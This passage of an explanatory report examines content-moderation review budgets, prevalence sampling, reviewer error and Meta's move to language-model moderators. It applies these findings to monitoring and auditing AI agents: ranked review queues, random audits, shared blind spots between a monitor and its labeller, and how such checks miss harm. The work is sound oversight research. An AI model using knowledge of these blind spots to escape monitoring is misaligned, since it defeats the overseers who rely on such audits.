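| French | 1.6% | 0.60% | 0.31 | 52 |
| German | 0.7% | 0.25% | 0.12 | 81 |

The main outcome is the share of exposure to hate that reviewers prevent. The researchers had no data on views, so they used reactions in the first ten minutes instead. They ranked tweets by

$$\text{hate score} \times \log(1 + \text{early reactions})$$

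and assumed that reviewers recognised every hateful tweet they saw. At the reported staffing, review prevented 24.5% of exposure on average across the six languages with staff figures. It made a meaningful difference in English, French and German and almost none in Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese. Recall at budget, which counts hateful tweets instead of reactions to them, ranged from about 1% in Spanish to 25% in German.

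Twitter would have needed 21,665 reviewers to prevent 80% of exposure in all eight languages, which would have cost 7.9% of its 2021 revenue of $5.08 billion. With one reviewer per tweet, it would have needed 7,222 reviewers and 2.6% of revenue. These costs cover only wages, not management, training or equipment. The researchers compared them with the largest fines regulators could impose. Preventing 80% of exposure in English alone would have cost 1.3% of revenue, while the United Kingdom's Online Safety Act allows fines of up to 10% of global turnover. For German, it would have cost about $21 million, less than half of the €50 million maximum under the German law then in force.

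Having reviewers check 80% of all hateful tweets would have cost 16.6% of revenue, about twice as much as preventing 80% of the exposure to them. Exposure is cheaper to reduce because a small share of hateful tweets gets most of the attention hateful tweets receive. About 11% of them drew 80% of the early reactions, and 67% drew none.

### Was the limit money or technique?

The researchers conclude that hate persisted because of how Twitter allocated its resources, not because of technical limits. Their cost estimates suggest that Twitter could have afforded much more review with the monitors available. But the amount of review needed also depends on the quality of the monitor. Eighty percent of the hate in the eight languages is 180,000 tweets a day. If a perfect monitor sent reviewers only those tweets, 675 people could review each one three times. With the real monitors, the simulation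 required 26,654 people. With a perfect monitor, a team about as large as the existing one could therefore have done the work, provided its members knew the right languages.

Which of the two limits matters more depends on the language. In Spanish, the monitor ranked hate comparatively well but X had only 20 proficient staff, so hiring would have helped a great deal. In Turkish, average precision was only 0.02, even though hate was more common than in most other languages, and reviewing 10% of tweets would catch only 40% of the hate. At the assumed wage of $20 an hour, the budget for English pays for about 1,100 reviewers, so roughly 95% of the 21,665 reviewers would work in other languages. Tonneau and colleagues attribute the high total mainly to Arabic and Turkish, where detection is hardest.

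Twitter may have had better monitors than the public ones in the simulation. Tonneau and colleagues point out that platforms can also use private models, users' histories and reports from other users. With a better ranking, Twitter would have needed fewer reviewers, which strengthens the case that it could have afforded to do more.

More reviewers would achieve little, however, if they left up most of the hateful tweets they saw. Data on user reports suggest this could happen, because no monitor is needed to find a post that a user has reported. *Basic Online Safety Expectations* (2024), by Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, gives figures obtained from Twitter. In the nine months before Elon Musk bought the company in October 2022, Australian users made about 865,000 reports of hateful conduct, and Twitter found a violation in 0.86% of them, though many of the reports may have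 been unfounded. In 2023 the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, reported 300 posts that it considered hateful. CCDH's *X Content Moderation Failure* (2023) reports that nearly 86% were still online a week later. The group chose the posts itself, so this is not a general miss rate. But both results suggest that some hate stayed up because the company interpreted its rules narrowly or did not act on reports, and a larger audit budget would not change either.

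The simulation probably overstates how effective the review would be, because it uses the same early reactions to rank tweets and to measure their exposure. In practice, a platform that ranks tweets after ten minutes can prevent only later exposure, which early reactions predict imperfectly. The formula also gives every tweet without early reactions a score of zero, however hateful it is, so two thirds of the hateful tweets go to the bottom of the queue, including any that spread later. Meta's ranking avoids this by adding a constant to the predicted views. A monitor for AI agents has no early reactions to count, so it would have to estimate an action's possible damage in advance, for example from the files or accounts the agent can change.

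The change of ownership adds some uncertainty about whose enforcement the audit measured. The tweets were posted about five weeks before the takeover, but most of the five-month wait came after it. The researchers attribute the low removal rate mainly to the old team because they assume most enforcement happens within the first weeks. eSafety's figures show a modest decline in review after the takeover. The number of moderators fell from 2,720 to 2,356 by May 2023, the median response time for reported tweets rose from 10 to 12 hours, and the share of Australian hate reports that Twitter upheld fell from 0.86% to 0.75%.

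The amount of hate changed more, rising by about 50% between January 2022 and June 2023, according to USC Viterbi's *A Platform Problem* (2025). If the base rate in the earlier example rose by half and the ranking stayed equally good, precision in the top 3.2% would increase from 4.5% to about 6.8%. Precision measured on a single day can therefore become outdated even if the monitor doesn't change.

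The simulation also takes the tweets of that day as fixed. Users wrote them on a platform where four in five hateful tweets stayed up. If Twitter had started to remove most hateful tweets, some users might have stopped posting them, and Twitter would have needed fewer reviewers. Others might have reworded their tweets to get lower scores from the monitor, and then even 21,665 reviewers might have prevented less than 80% of the exposure.

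## Random samples that measure what review misses

The researchers who audited Twitter drew tweets at random, so they could count the hateful ones that stayed online. A platform can't get that count from its own ranked queue, because posts the monitor scores low don't get labeled.

Figures about removals don't measure what review misses. Facebook (2021) reported that, of the hate speech it removed, its software had found more than 97% before any user complained, up from 23.6% when it first published the figure. Yet Facebook's researchers estimated that the company acted on only about 3–5% of hate speech, according to Engadget's *Meta's latest transparency report details bullying on Facebook and Instagram*. Both numbers can be right. If users write 1,000 hateful posts and the platform removes 40, of which its software found 39 first, the software accounts for 97.5% of removals, but 96% of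 the hateful posts stay up. Facebook acknowledged that the 97% figure doesn't show what the company misses, and called prevalence its most important measure.

### Prevalence surveys

Facebook measures prevalence by sampling the content people saw and working out how much of it broke the rules. A post with a million views is a million times as likely to enter the sample as a post with one view, so the result is the share of views that went to violating posts. The sample can include harmful posts that the platform never detected, reviewed too late or wrongly left up. YouTube publishes a similar figure, the Violative View Rate, by having reviewers check a sample of viewed videos, according to Google's *Transparency Report*.

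Wei, Zufall and Jia (2024) point out in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* that a survey can also give the recall of a whole moderation system. If 1% of 100,000 posts violate a rule and the platform removes 200 of those 1,000, its recall is 20%. This calculation needs the share of all posts that violate the rule, including removed posts, so prevalence weighted by views won't work. The Act requires platforms to report the "accuracy" of their automated moderation, and Wei and colleagues argue that this should mean precision and recall, since plain accuracy is not very informative when violations are rare.

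Outsiders have measured recall on Reddit, a network of discussion communities run by volunteer moderators. In *Measuring the Prevalence of Anti-Social Behavior in Online Communities* (2022), Park, Seering and Bernstein studied 97 of Reddit's most popular communities. Moderators removed about one in twenty of the comments that broke widely shared norms in 2016–17, and about one in ten in December 2020. The norms covered personal attacks and vulgar slurs, which some communities allow, so moderators may have left some of these comments up on purpose.

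### How many random audits it takes

In the simplest survey, every item has the same chance of selection. Suppose auditors check *n* random actions by an AI agent and find nothing harmful. If the true rate of harm is *p*, the chance of such a clean sample is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times. The highest rate that still leaves a 5% chance is the upper bound at 95% confidence:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad \text{which gives} \quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

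After 3,000 clean audits, the auditors can say with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than about 0.1%. Lowering that bound to 0.01% takes about 30,000 clean audits. *A series of posts on understanding Martin Bland's 'Detecting a single event'* (2025) stresses that the risk may be above zero even when no events are observed.

These bounds are weak when harm is rare. In the earlier example, 80 of the agent's 100 harmful actions reach the queue, and the other 20 are among 990,000 actions that nobody reviews. If auditors check 3,000 of those at random and find no harm, up to about 990 harmful actions could still be there. The 80 in the queue could be anywhere from 7% to 100% of all harmful actions. To show that recall is at least 80%, auditors would need to check more than 130,000 random actions without finding any harm, and they would probably find some before then.

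Estimating the rate takes more audits than bounding it. If a sample contains *k* harmful items, the 95% margin of error is roughly 2/√*k* of the estimate, so 100 harmful items give a margin of about 20%. Liu (2019), in *Estimating the prevalence of rare events*, uses the same figure of about 100 for YouTube and notes that uniform samples usually contain no violations of the rarer policies. To find 100 harmful actions at a base rate of 0.01%, auditors would need about a million uniform draws, which is every action in the example.

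### Pinterest's weighted sample

Platforms reduce the number of items they need to sample by sampling risky items more often and then correcting the estimate for the oversampling. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of this kind that has run daily for more than a year at Pinterest, an image-sharing platform.

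The system starts with every post that received at least one view that day. It takes each post's number of views, *C*, and a risk score, *s*, from the models that Pinterest uses to enforce its rules. If a post has no score yet, the system fills in a typical one, such as the day's median. Each post then gets the weight

$$w = C \times (s + \varepsilon),$$

where ε is a small constant that gives even a post with a score near zero some chance of selection. A post's probability *p* of selection in any one draw is its weight divided by the sum of all weights. To avoid storing tens of millions of posts, the system gives each one a random number that tends to be lower for posts with higher weights, and keeps the posts with the lowest numbers.

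A language model then labels each sampled post, with *Y* = 1 for a violation and *Y* = 0 otherwise. The estimate of prevalence is

$$\text{prevalence} = \frac{\text{sum of } C \times Y / p}{\text{sum of } C / p},$$

where both sums run over the sampled posts. Dividing by *p* undoes the uneven sampling, because a post with a tenth of the chance of selection counts ten times as much. With these weights the views cancel out, and each sampled post simply counts in proportion to 1/(*s* + ε).

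Some invented numbers show how this works. A platform has 100,000 posts with equal views. The risk score is 0.9 for 10,000 of them, of which 200 are violations, and 0.1 for the other 90,000, of which 90 are violations. True prevalence is 0.29%. The two groups have equal total weight, so 10,000 draws contain about 5,000 posts from each, with about 100 violations from the high-scoring group and five from the low-scoring group. A low-scoring post counts nine times as much as a high-scoring one, so the estimate is

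$$\frac{100 \times 1 + 5 \times 9}{5{,}000 \times 1 + 5{,}000 \times 9} = \frac{145}{50{,}000} = 0.29\%.$$

If the risk score is worthless and 0.29% of posts in each group violate the rules, the draws contain about 14.5 violations from each group on average. The numerator is 14.5 × 1 + 14.5 × 9 = 145, and the estimate is again 0.29%. The score changes which posts the system draws, but the exact probability of each draw is known, so the system can correct for it. The estimate is less precise, however, because it now depends on 29 violations instead of 105. The 95% margin of error grows from about 30% of the estimate to about 47%. A uniform sample of the same size would have a margin of about 36%, so sampling by a worthless score is worse than using no score.

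Dobi and colleagues tested this with a simulated population in which 0.5% of posts were violations. Making the risk scores moderately worse widened the 95% confidence interval by 27%, and making them much worse widened it by 63%. The average estimate stayed within 0.3% of the true value throughout. With good scores, weighting by risk made the interval about 46% narrower than weighting by views alone. In actual use at Pinterest, weighting by risk increased the share of violations in the samples by a factor of 6 to 11, depending on the policy.

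Sampling risky posts even more heavily can make the estimate less precise. When Dobi and colleagues raised the scores to the fourth power, a fifth of the sampled posts were violations, but the interval was 2.9 times as wide as with the ordinary scores. Low-scoring posts were so unlikely to be sampled that the few selected dominated the estimate. Liu derives a more cautious rule for scores that are true probabilities, sampling in proportion to the square root of the risk. If two videos had the same number of views, one with 100 times the risk of the other would be only ten times as likely to be sampled.

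Blind spots also make the interval less reliable. In the invented example, most of the uncertainty comes from the five low-scoring violations. If a sample happens to contain only two, the estimate falls to about 0.24%, and the calculated interval narrows when it should widen. In one of Liu's examples, the same problem makes the calculated standard error at least 9% too small about a third of the time, even with 10,000 draws. *Confidence Intervals for Rate Estimation with Importance Sampling in Autonomous Vehicle Evaluation* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem in how Waymo, which makes self-driving cars, estimates the rates of rare driving events.

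Liu's remedy is to draw 10% to 50% of the sample without using the risk score. If the share is 20%, no item can count more than five times as much as it would in an ordinary random sample. This also helps when people learn to post violations that get low scores. Every sampled item needs a verdict. If reviewers start with the highest scores and run out of time, the missing verdicts will mostly be for low-scoring items, which can bias the estimate.

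### Labels from a language model

The language model that labels Pinterest's samples receives the post and a description of the policy, and returns a verdict with a short reason. Before using the model for a policy, Pinterest tests it on a *gold set*, posts that specialists in the policy have labelled. It also compares the model's prevalence estimates with those from a majority vote of three human reviewers. Once the model is in use, people check a random subsample of the daily posts, and specialists keep adding to the gold set.

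*Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest* (Tian, Paine and colleagues, 2026) describes two kinds of continuing test. One uses the newest posts in the gold set to check whether the model can handle new content. The other repeats an old test with the same posts, model and instructions, so a different result points to a technical fault.

Dobi and colleagues report that a thousand labels from the model cost about 95% less than a thousand from human reviewers and arrive about 15 times as fast. The system labels more than a million posts a day, roughly 100 times as many as human reviewers could, and Pinterest now measures prevalence daily instead of monthly or quarterly. Tian and colleagues report that the model costs less than a thirtieth as much as human review and is 10 times as fast, but they compare it with three human labels per post.

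The accuracy figures are harder to interpret. Dobi and colleagues report that the model's accuracy was within about 3.2% of a human reviewer's, and its F1 score within about 0.5%. The same two differences appear in Tian and colleagues' results for GPT-4.1 on a gold set of adult content. GPT-4.1's recall was 9 percentage points higher than a human reviewer's, so it found more of the violations, but its *false positive rate*, the share of harmless posts it wrongly flagged, was 20 points higher. The higher recall and the extra false positives nearly cancel in the F1 score because the gold set has similar numbers of violations and harmless posts, but they would not on a platform where almost every post is harmless. The false positive rate on ordinary posts is probably much lower, since a gold set includes many difficult cases.

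Newer models did better in Dobi and colleagues' tests. A majority vote of three models scored 1.8 F1 points below a single human reviewer on one policy and 0.6 points below on another. Its false positive rate was 2.7 points lower than the human's on the first policy and 0.6 points higher on the second. A majority vote of three people scored about 3 F1 points above the single reviewer on both policies.

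### When most flags are false

Reweighting corrects for how the system chose the posts, but not for wrong labels. Suppose 0.1% of a million items are harmful, and the labeller catches 90% of harmful items but wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless ones. It flags 900 of the 1,000 harmful items and 4,995 of the 999,000 harmless ones. The measured rate is

$$0.9 \times 0.1\% + 0.005 \times 99.9\% \approx 0.59\%,$$

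almost six times the true rate, and about 85% of the flags are false. The missed items hardly matter by comparison. A labeller that caught every harmful item would report 0.60%.

If the two error rates are known, the *Rogan–Gladen correction* recovers the true rate:

$$\text{true rate} = \frac{\text{measured rate} - \text{false positive rate}}{\text{share of harm caught} - \text{false positive rate}} = \frac{0.5895\% - 0.5\%}{90\% - 0.5\%} = 0.1\%.$$

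This correction is hard to make accurately because it subtracts two nearly equal numbers. If people estimated the false positive rate at 0.45% instead of 0.5%, the corrected rate would be 0.16%, and if they estimated it at 0.55%, the corrected rate would be 0.04%. Even to estimate the false positive rate to within 0.05 percentage points, with 95% confidence, people would have to check about 76,000 harmless items. Those items also have to come from the same random sample, because a gold set full of difficult cases would give the wrong rate.

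Pinterest normally shows the uncorrected figure on its internal dashboards. Dobi and colleagues suggest correcting it once the false positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured prevalence. Pinterest keeps its actual prevalence confidential, so outsiders can't tell how large the errors are relative to it.

Another solution is to have people check what the software flags. Park and colleagues set their classifiers to catch 99% of violating comments, accepting many false alarms, and had people check a sample of the flagged comments. In the numerical example, people would review 5,895 flagged items instead of a million. If they judged them all correctly, they would find 900 harmful items, and the estimate would be 0.09%, which is only slightly too low.

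The measured rate can also change when reviewers label samples differently. Prevalence of adult nudity on Instagram appeared to rise from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% in late 2025, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026). Meta attributed the rise to better training and new procedures for reviewers, which changed how they labelled the samples. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) gave largely the same explanation for several increases a quarter earlier. A change in the rules can have a similar effect. YouTube reported a slight increase in its Violative View Rate after it tightened its policy on online gambling.

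Changes in how prevalence is measured make trends hard to interpret. The measured prevalence of nudity on Facebook fell from 0.10–0.11% in late 2025 to 0.07–0.08% in the second quarter of 2026. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) attributes this fall to language models that closed gaps in enforcement. But Meta had said in March that its next reports would also use AI to measure prevalence, so some of the fall could come from the change in measurement.

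The survey excludes some harm by definition. According to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report*, the company's prevalence figure for bullying covers only cases that a reviewer can recognise without deeper context. A message that only the victim would recognise as a threat isn't counted, however large the sample.

### Random audits of AI agents

A language model could label a million agent actions, which human auditors could not, but it would have to make different mistakes from the monitor. Pinterest keeps its labelling model separate from the models that enforce its rules. If a developer used the same trusted model to score actions and to label the sample, an action that the model failed to recognize as harmful would get a low score and then a harmless label. The survey's estimate of the harm rate would be too low, and its narrow confidence interval would miss the true rate.

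Human auditors have the same limitation to a lesser degree. If they recognise 70% of the harmful actions they see, 3,000 clean audits support a bound of about 0.14% instead of 0.1%. If they cannot recognise some type of harm at all, clean audits provide no evidence of how common it is.

Weighted sampling helps less for agents than for posts if harm is very rare. Even if it increased the share of harmful actions in the sample elevenfold, from 0.01% to 0.11%, auditors would need to review about 90,000 sampled actions to find 100 harmful ones. The developer would also have to weight actions by possible damage instead of views. Otherwise, a deleted test file would count as much as a deleted customer database.

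Developers could get more from each survey by reusing its labels. *Calibrate Globally, Measure Everywhere* (Xu, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest does this when it tests changes to its service. The company uses its daily samples to estimate what share of posts at each model score belong to a category. It can then estimate how common the category is in any test group from the scores alone. In about 300 checks, the method's 95% interval contained the language model's direct estimate 92% of the time. A developer could estimate the rate of harm in a new use of an agent in the same way, but only if a given score corresponds to the same chance of harm there. This could stop being true if a new agent does harm in unfamiliar ways, and the developer would need fresh labels to notice.

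Random audits rarely stop a particular harmful action. Auditors who check a random 1% of actions have a 99% chance of missing any given one, and even if they catch it, they are too late to stop it unless the developer holds sampled actions for review. If a harm would be unacceptable even once in a million actions, auditors would need to check about three million random actions and find no harm to support the claim that it is rarer than that. A developer would therefore spend only part of the audit budget on random samples and the rest on the ranked queue.

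Finding even one harmful action can still be valuable. In a uniform 1% sample, each harmful action that auditors find represents about 100 among all the actions sampled from, although when they find only one, the true number could easily be a few or several hundred. If the monitor gave that action a low score, auditors can search the logs for similar ones, and the developer can use them to retrain the monitor.

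## Human error on platforms and the move to AI reviewers

Ranked queues and random samples both depend on reviewers who recognise harm when they see it. The auditors' 70% hit rate in the earlier example was only an illustration, and platforms rarely publish the real figure. They do publish how often they reverse their decisions, and journalists and researchers have described how moderators work. This evidence gives a rough idea of how often reviewers are wrong and why.

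### Workload and quality checks

In 2021, Meta's reviewers each handled roughly 130 items a day, or a little under four minutes per item in an eight-hour shift. Some moderators work much faster. Casey Newton's 2019 investigation for The Verge, *The Trauma Floor*, described one at a Facebook contractor in Phoenix who judged up to 400 posts a day and spent less than 30 seconds on each.

The moderator made about 1,500 decisions a week, and the contractor had a second employee review a sample of 50 or 60. The target was 95% accuracy, and the Phoenix site as a whole was at about 92%.

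A sample of that size gives little information about one person's accuracy. In about 46% of weeks, a moderator who is right exactly 95% of the time will miss the target by making three or more mistakes in a sample of 50. A 95% target is also easy to meet when most items are harmless. In the Twitter example, a reviewer who approved every tweet in the queue without reading it would be right 95.5% of the time but have a hit rate of zero.

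Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, wrote in 2018 that review teams made the wrong call in more than one in ten cases, depending on the type of content. At 2 million reviews a day, Meta's volume in 2021, an error rate of one in ten would mean 200,000 wrong calls daily.

Agreement between reviewers is easier to measure than accuracy, because nobody has to know the right answer. If two reviewers are each right 90% of the time and make their mistakes independently, they will agree on 82% of items (81% where both are right and 1% where both are wrong). A majority vote of three such reviewers would be right about 97% of the time. But if all three misread a rule in the same way, they will agree on the wrong answer and the vote will not correct it.

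### What complaints reveal

Meta's *Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) covers the European Union in the first half of 2025. Facebook removed 23.8 million posts and other items of ordinary user content, 81% of them automatically. Users filed 2.25 million complaints about such removals, including some removals from earlier months. Facebook restored 786,034 items, or 35% of the number contested. The share restored varied greatly depending on which rule Facebook had applied.

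| Reason for removal | Share of removals that were automated | Complaints | Restored, as a share of complaints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violence and incitement | 11% | 120,055 | 16% |
| Bullying and harassment | 15% | 312,166 | 17% |
| Hateful conduct | 49% | 197,216 | 12% |
| Dangerous individuals and organisations | 71% | 86,075 | 41% |
| Adult sexual solicitation and explicit language | 78% | 100,417 | 58% |
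| Adult nudity and sexual activity | 94% | 396,344 | 55% |
| Spam | 99% | 389,031 | 27% |

Complaints succeeded about one time in six for bullying and incitement, where people made most of the removals, and more than half the time for nudity, where software made nearly all of them. This doesn't show that people are three times as accurate, because errors are harder to identify in some categories than in others. A second reviewer can usually tell whether a photo shows nudity, but has much more trouble deciding whether a remark is bullying, and may repeat the first reviewer's error by applying the same vague rule. Spam also doesn't fit the pattern, since software made almost all of those removals and only about a quarter of the complaints succeeded.

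Users who complained that Facebook had left up a post they reported fared worse. Facebook removed 190,252 items in response to their 1.94 million complaints, or about 10%. Many of these complaints may have been unfounded. The reviews were also quick. Across Facebook and Instagram, the median complaint got a decision within 0.9 hours, including waiting time.

Complaints probably expose only a minority of wrongful removals. Meta estimated that about one in ten of its removals worldwide in the third quarter of 2025 was a mistake. If the same rate applied to Facebook in the EU earlier that year, about 2.4 million of the 23.8 million removals were wrong, and the 786,034 restorations corrected at most a third of them. Meta also expressed the worldwide mistakes as a share of all items that users produced, which gave a much lower rate of less than one in 1,000 because nearly all content stays up.

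Users in the EU who are still unhappy after complaining to a platform can go to independent dispute bodies. Pingen reports that these bodies reviewed more than 1,800 cases against large platforms and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the disputes they resolved. People who take a dispute that far probably have stronger cases than most.

Davies (2026) reported that one of these bodies, Appeals Centre Europe, received more than 24,000 disputes in the year to March 2026. According to its transparency report, the centre also accepts disputes about potentially harmful content that a platform left up, so its cases can include missed violations as well as wrongful removals.

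### Unclear rules, missing context and tiredness

Some errors come from the rules or from how a company explains them. For example, measured nudity on Instagram rose after Meta improved its reviewers' training. The training changed how reviewers understood the policy, though the written policy may have stayed the same. A company can find these errors by having reviewers and the specialists who wrote the policy judge the same posts, and it can reduce them with clearer rules and worked examples.

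Other errors happen because the reviewer lacks information. In Brazil's 2026 election, President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva's campaign complained that Meta's automatic translation had turned a comment calling his opponent a future prisoner into one calling him the future president (Wallace, 2026, *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings*). Even a careful, well-rested reviewer who relied on that translation would mistake the insult for a compliment. Meta gives its reviewers some of the context they need, including short notes on what certain words mean and a tool that highlights regional slurs. An auditor of AI agents could need similar notes on what an unfamiliar command does, or a record of the instructions that led to it.

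The evidence that tiredness explains human error is mixed. Earlier researchers had suggested that crowd workers, people who do small paid tasks online, tire of long repetitive jobs or start to do the minimum. Hata, Krishna and colleagues (2017) tested this in *A Glimpse Far into the Future* with nine million annotations from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for such tasks. Workers who stayed for weeks or months produced work of very steady quality, which the researchers could predict from each worker's first few tasks. When the researchers raised the required quality, workers below the new standard did not improve and tended to leave.

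These results are evidence against a slow decline over months. They are weaker evidence about a single shift, because crowd workers can stop whenever they like, and those who tire quickly may drop out of the data. A moderator with a daily quota cannot stop when tired, and often has to look at violence or abuse. A fair test would assign posts at random throughout the shift and compare each moderator's hit rate in the first and last hours. Without random assignment, a decline late in the shift could be due to harder posts arriving in the evening.

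How a developer should spend its auditing budget depends partly on why auditors miss problems. Breaks and shorter shifts help only with tiredness. If most misses come from unclear rules or missing context, a well-rested auditor will miss nearly as many problems as a tired one.

### Coming to believe false claims

Moderators see the same false claims repeatedly, and repetition can make a claim more believable, which psychologists call the *illusory truth effect*. Lin, Savio and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy prompts protect professional content moderators from the illusory truth effect*, tested this on staff at TaskUs, which moderates content for large technology firms.

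In the first experiment, 199 moderators, most of them in India and the Philippines, took part during their shifts. Each read 16 headlines about COVID-19, half of them false, and rated how interesting they were. After some questionnaires, they rated the accuracy of those 16 headlines and 32 new ones. They rated 45.3% of the new headlines as true and 48.5% of the repeated ones, a relative increase of 7.1%.

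Repetition raised the moderators' belief in true and false headlines by similar amounts, so it made them more credulous but not noticeably worse at telling the two apart. It also had a much smaller effect on ratings than whether the headline was true. Repetition raised accuracy ratings by 0.10 points on a six-point scale, while true headlines scored 0.66 points higher than false ones.

The second experiment tested a remedy on 239 other moderators. Some rated how accurate the first 16 headlines were, while the rest rated how interesting they were, as in the first experiment. Among those who rated interest, repetition again raised belief in false headlines, by 0.09 points. Rating accuracy first lowered the effect of repetition by 0.15 points, enough to cancel it, although the 95% interval for the reduction ran from 0.02 to 0.28. Lin and colleagues found the same protection in surveys of 2,181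 members of the public in the two countries.

Other research supports both findings but suggests that the protection wears off. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants. After a correction for publication bias, repetition raised belief by 0.37 standard deviations on average. When people had judged a statement's truth the first time they saw it, the increase was 0.10, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. This protection seemed to disappear after about two days. General warnings that some statements might be false made no clear difference.

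The TaskUs experiments measured belief, not moderation decisions. A moderator who half believes a claim about vaccines can still remove it if the rule names that claim. The risk is greater when the reviewer has to decide what is true. An auditor who reads the same false explanation in hundreds of an agent's logs is in a similar position. A developer could use the same remedy by asking auditors to record, for each log, whether the evidence supports the explanation, but would have to keep asking because of the two-day limit.

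### YouTube in 2020 and TikTok since 2024

When a platform suddenly cuts human review, it creates a natural experiment, a change in conditions that no researcher arranged. The best-known case is from the spring of 2020, when the pandemic kept many YouTube reviewers out of their offices and the company let software remove more videos without a human check.

From April to June 2020, YouTube removed 11.4 million videos, compared with about 6.1 million from January to March, according to its own figures. Users appealed about 320,000 of the removals, and YouTube reinstated about half of those videos, up from a quarter of appealed videos in the previous three months. Later that year, the company began to return more of the work to people.

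Mistaken removals clearly rose, but the shortage of reviewers was not the only cause. YouTube had also decided to accept lower accuracy on violent extremism and child safety in order to miss fewer harmful videos. Fewer reviewers and a lower threshold for removal would each have increased wrongful removals, and the figures do not separate the two effects. Users appealed only a small share of removals, fewer than 3%, and the reinstated videos made up about 1.4% of all removals.

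TikTok's cut has been slower and larger. Drecksler reports that it had 3,738 moderators for the EU in the first half of 2026, down from 6,354 in October 2024. TikTok (2025) reported that its moderation systems were 99.2% accurate in the first half of 2025, and Social Media Today quoted 97.6% for the second half. The two figures may not be comparable, because the first covers TikTok's moderation systems in general and the second covers only automated decisions. If they are, the share of mistakes tripled, from 0.8% to 2.4%. Neither figure counts violating content that was missed, where losing reviewers might do the most damage.

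### Meta's switch to language models

Meta's change in 2026 goes further, because language models are taking over judgements that people used to make. In March, Meta said it would deploy more advanced AI systems over the next few years, wherever they consistently outperformed its existing methods. In early tests, the systems found twice as much adult sexual solicitation as Meta's review teams, with over 60% fewer mistakes, and stopped 5,000 scam attempts a day that no team had caught. Meta said it previously covered about 80 languages, and that the new systems worked in languages spoken by 98% of people online.

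These were favourable areas for a first test. Sexual solicitation was among the categories where Facebook had restored most of the contested removals in Europe in 2025, so there was room for improvement. Scams suit software because the evidence is often spread over many small signals. Meta's example is an account takeover with a login from a new place, a changed password and an edited profile, each of which looks harmless to a person.

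Meta said at the same time that it would rely less on outside contractors. These had included Accenture, according to Bloomberg Government's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026). The Straits Times' *Meta in Spanish lawsuit over mass content moderator layoffs* (2026) reports that Telus, a Canadian company, had already laid off 2,062 people in Barcelona in 2025, citing the end of its contract with Meta. A Spanish union has asked a court to cancel the layoffs.

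By June, language models were handling about half of the review requests that people used to handle, and Meta was aiming for 90% in some categories, according to Wallace's summary of a Financial Times report. Meta told the Financial Times that its models made 13% fewer errors than human reviewers and caught 10% more violations. Some employees said the change was happening too fast and with too little oversight.

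The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* adds, from the same report, that Meta trains the models on past decisions by human reviewers and had recently told staff to switch from Google's Gemini to its own model, Muse Spark, for moderation. A test result for one model may not hold for its replacement, so Meta would have to repeat the comparison with people after each switch.

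*Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) summarises a much worse account that Meta employees gave the Guardian in November. They said the AI systems often missed nuance, especially in languages other than English, and took down posts that broke no rule. They described "skeleton teams", some with half or two thirds of their former staff. One employee had tried to contact certain teams about a problem and found that they no longer existed. Meta replied with the same two figures, 13% and 10%, and said they were averages from its latest tests.

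Several public errors occurred in the same months. During Brazil's election, Lula's campaign accused Meta of restricting its posts, and the electoral court ordered the company to treat both candidates equally. Meta blamed technical errors and promised, among other measures, that a person would review within two hours any automatic restriction of a presidential campaign's advertising account. In the United States, Meta suspended the Instagram account of No Kings, a protest movement, for about 90 minutes on the day of its national protests.

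These cases are limited evidence against the language models, because neither of Meta's explanations for the No Kings suspension involves a language model misjudging a post. Meta first attributed the suspension to an unusually high rate of activity, and a day later to security systems that had detected an AI tool reading profiles and posts. The cases do show that an automatic error can cause harm within an hour or two, before a depleted team reviews it.

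Meta also had trouble with automation outside moderation. According to The Next Web's *Meta planned to cut some teams by 60%*, which summarises a Reuters investigation, Meta explored cutting many teams by up to 60% and having AI agents take over much of the work, but it abandoned the most aggressive part of the plan when the technology did not perform as hoped.

### Comparisons outside Meta

Outsiders cannot repeat Meta's test, but others have compared people and models on different material. *AI vs. Human Moderators* (Levi et al., 2025), from the advertising-safety company Zefr, compared them on videos that advertisers might want to avoid. The human reviewers reached an F1 score of 0.98 and the best models 0.91. Those models are now almost two years old. In Pinterest's more recent tests, a vote of three models came within two F1 points of a single human reviewer.

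The comparisons differ on whether people or models moderate better, which is unsurprising because human reviewers work under different conditions. The Zefr reviewers were specialists with a narrow task, while a contractor's moderator may have 30 seconds per post and a long list of rules. A model could therefore outperform the average moderator at Meta but not a trained specialist. The specialist is the better comparison for auditing AI agents, because a developer with a small audit budget would presumably spend it on people who understand the agent's work.

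### How both accounts of Meta can be true

Meta's figures and its employees' complaints do not contradict each other, because an average can improve while some groups do worse. Suppose human reviewers are wrong in 10% of cases in every language. A model is wrong in 8% of cases in the languages that make up nine tenths of the work, and in 15% of cases in the others. Its overall error rate is

$$0.9 \times 8\% + 0.1 \times 15\% = 8.7\%,$$

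which is 13% fewer mistakes than the reviewers make. In the smaller languages, however, mistakes have risen by half. (The numbers are invented, apart from the 13%.) An employee who works on one of those languages would see only the increase.

Meta's European figures show how wide such differences can be. Its *automation overturn rate* is the share of automatic decisions that it later reversed. The rate was 4.1% for Facebook and Instagram together in the first half of 2025. For user content on Facebook, it was 10.7% in English, 20.6% in Spanish, 23.1% in Italian and 24.7% in Maltese. Even the lowest rate, 5.9% in Slovenian, was above the overall figure, probably because the overall figure also includes accounts, of which Facebook alone closed 105 million automatically. A language's rate can also be low because few people check decisions in it, so few mistakes come to light.

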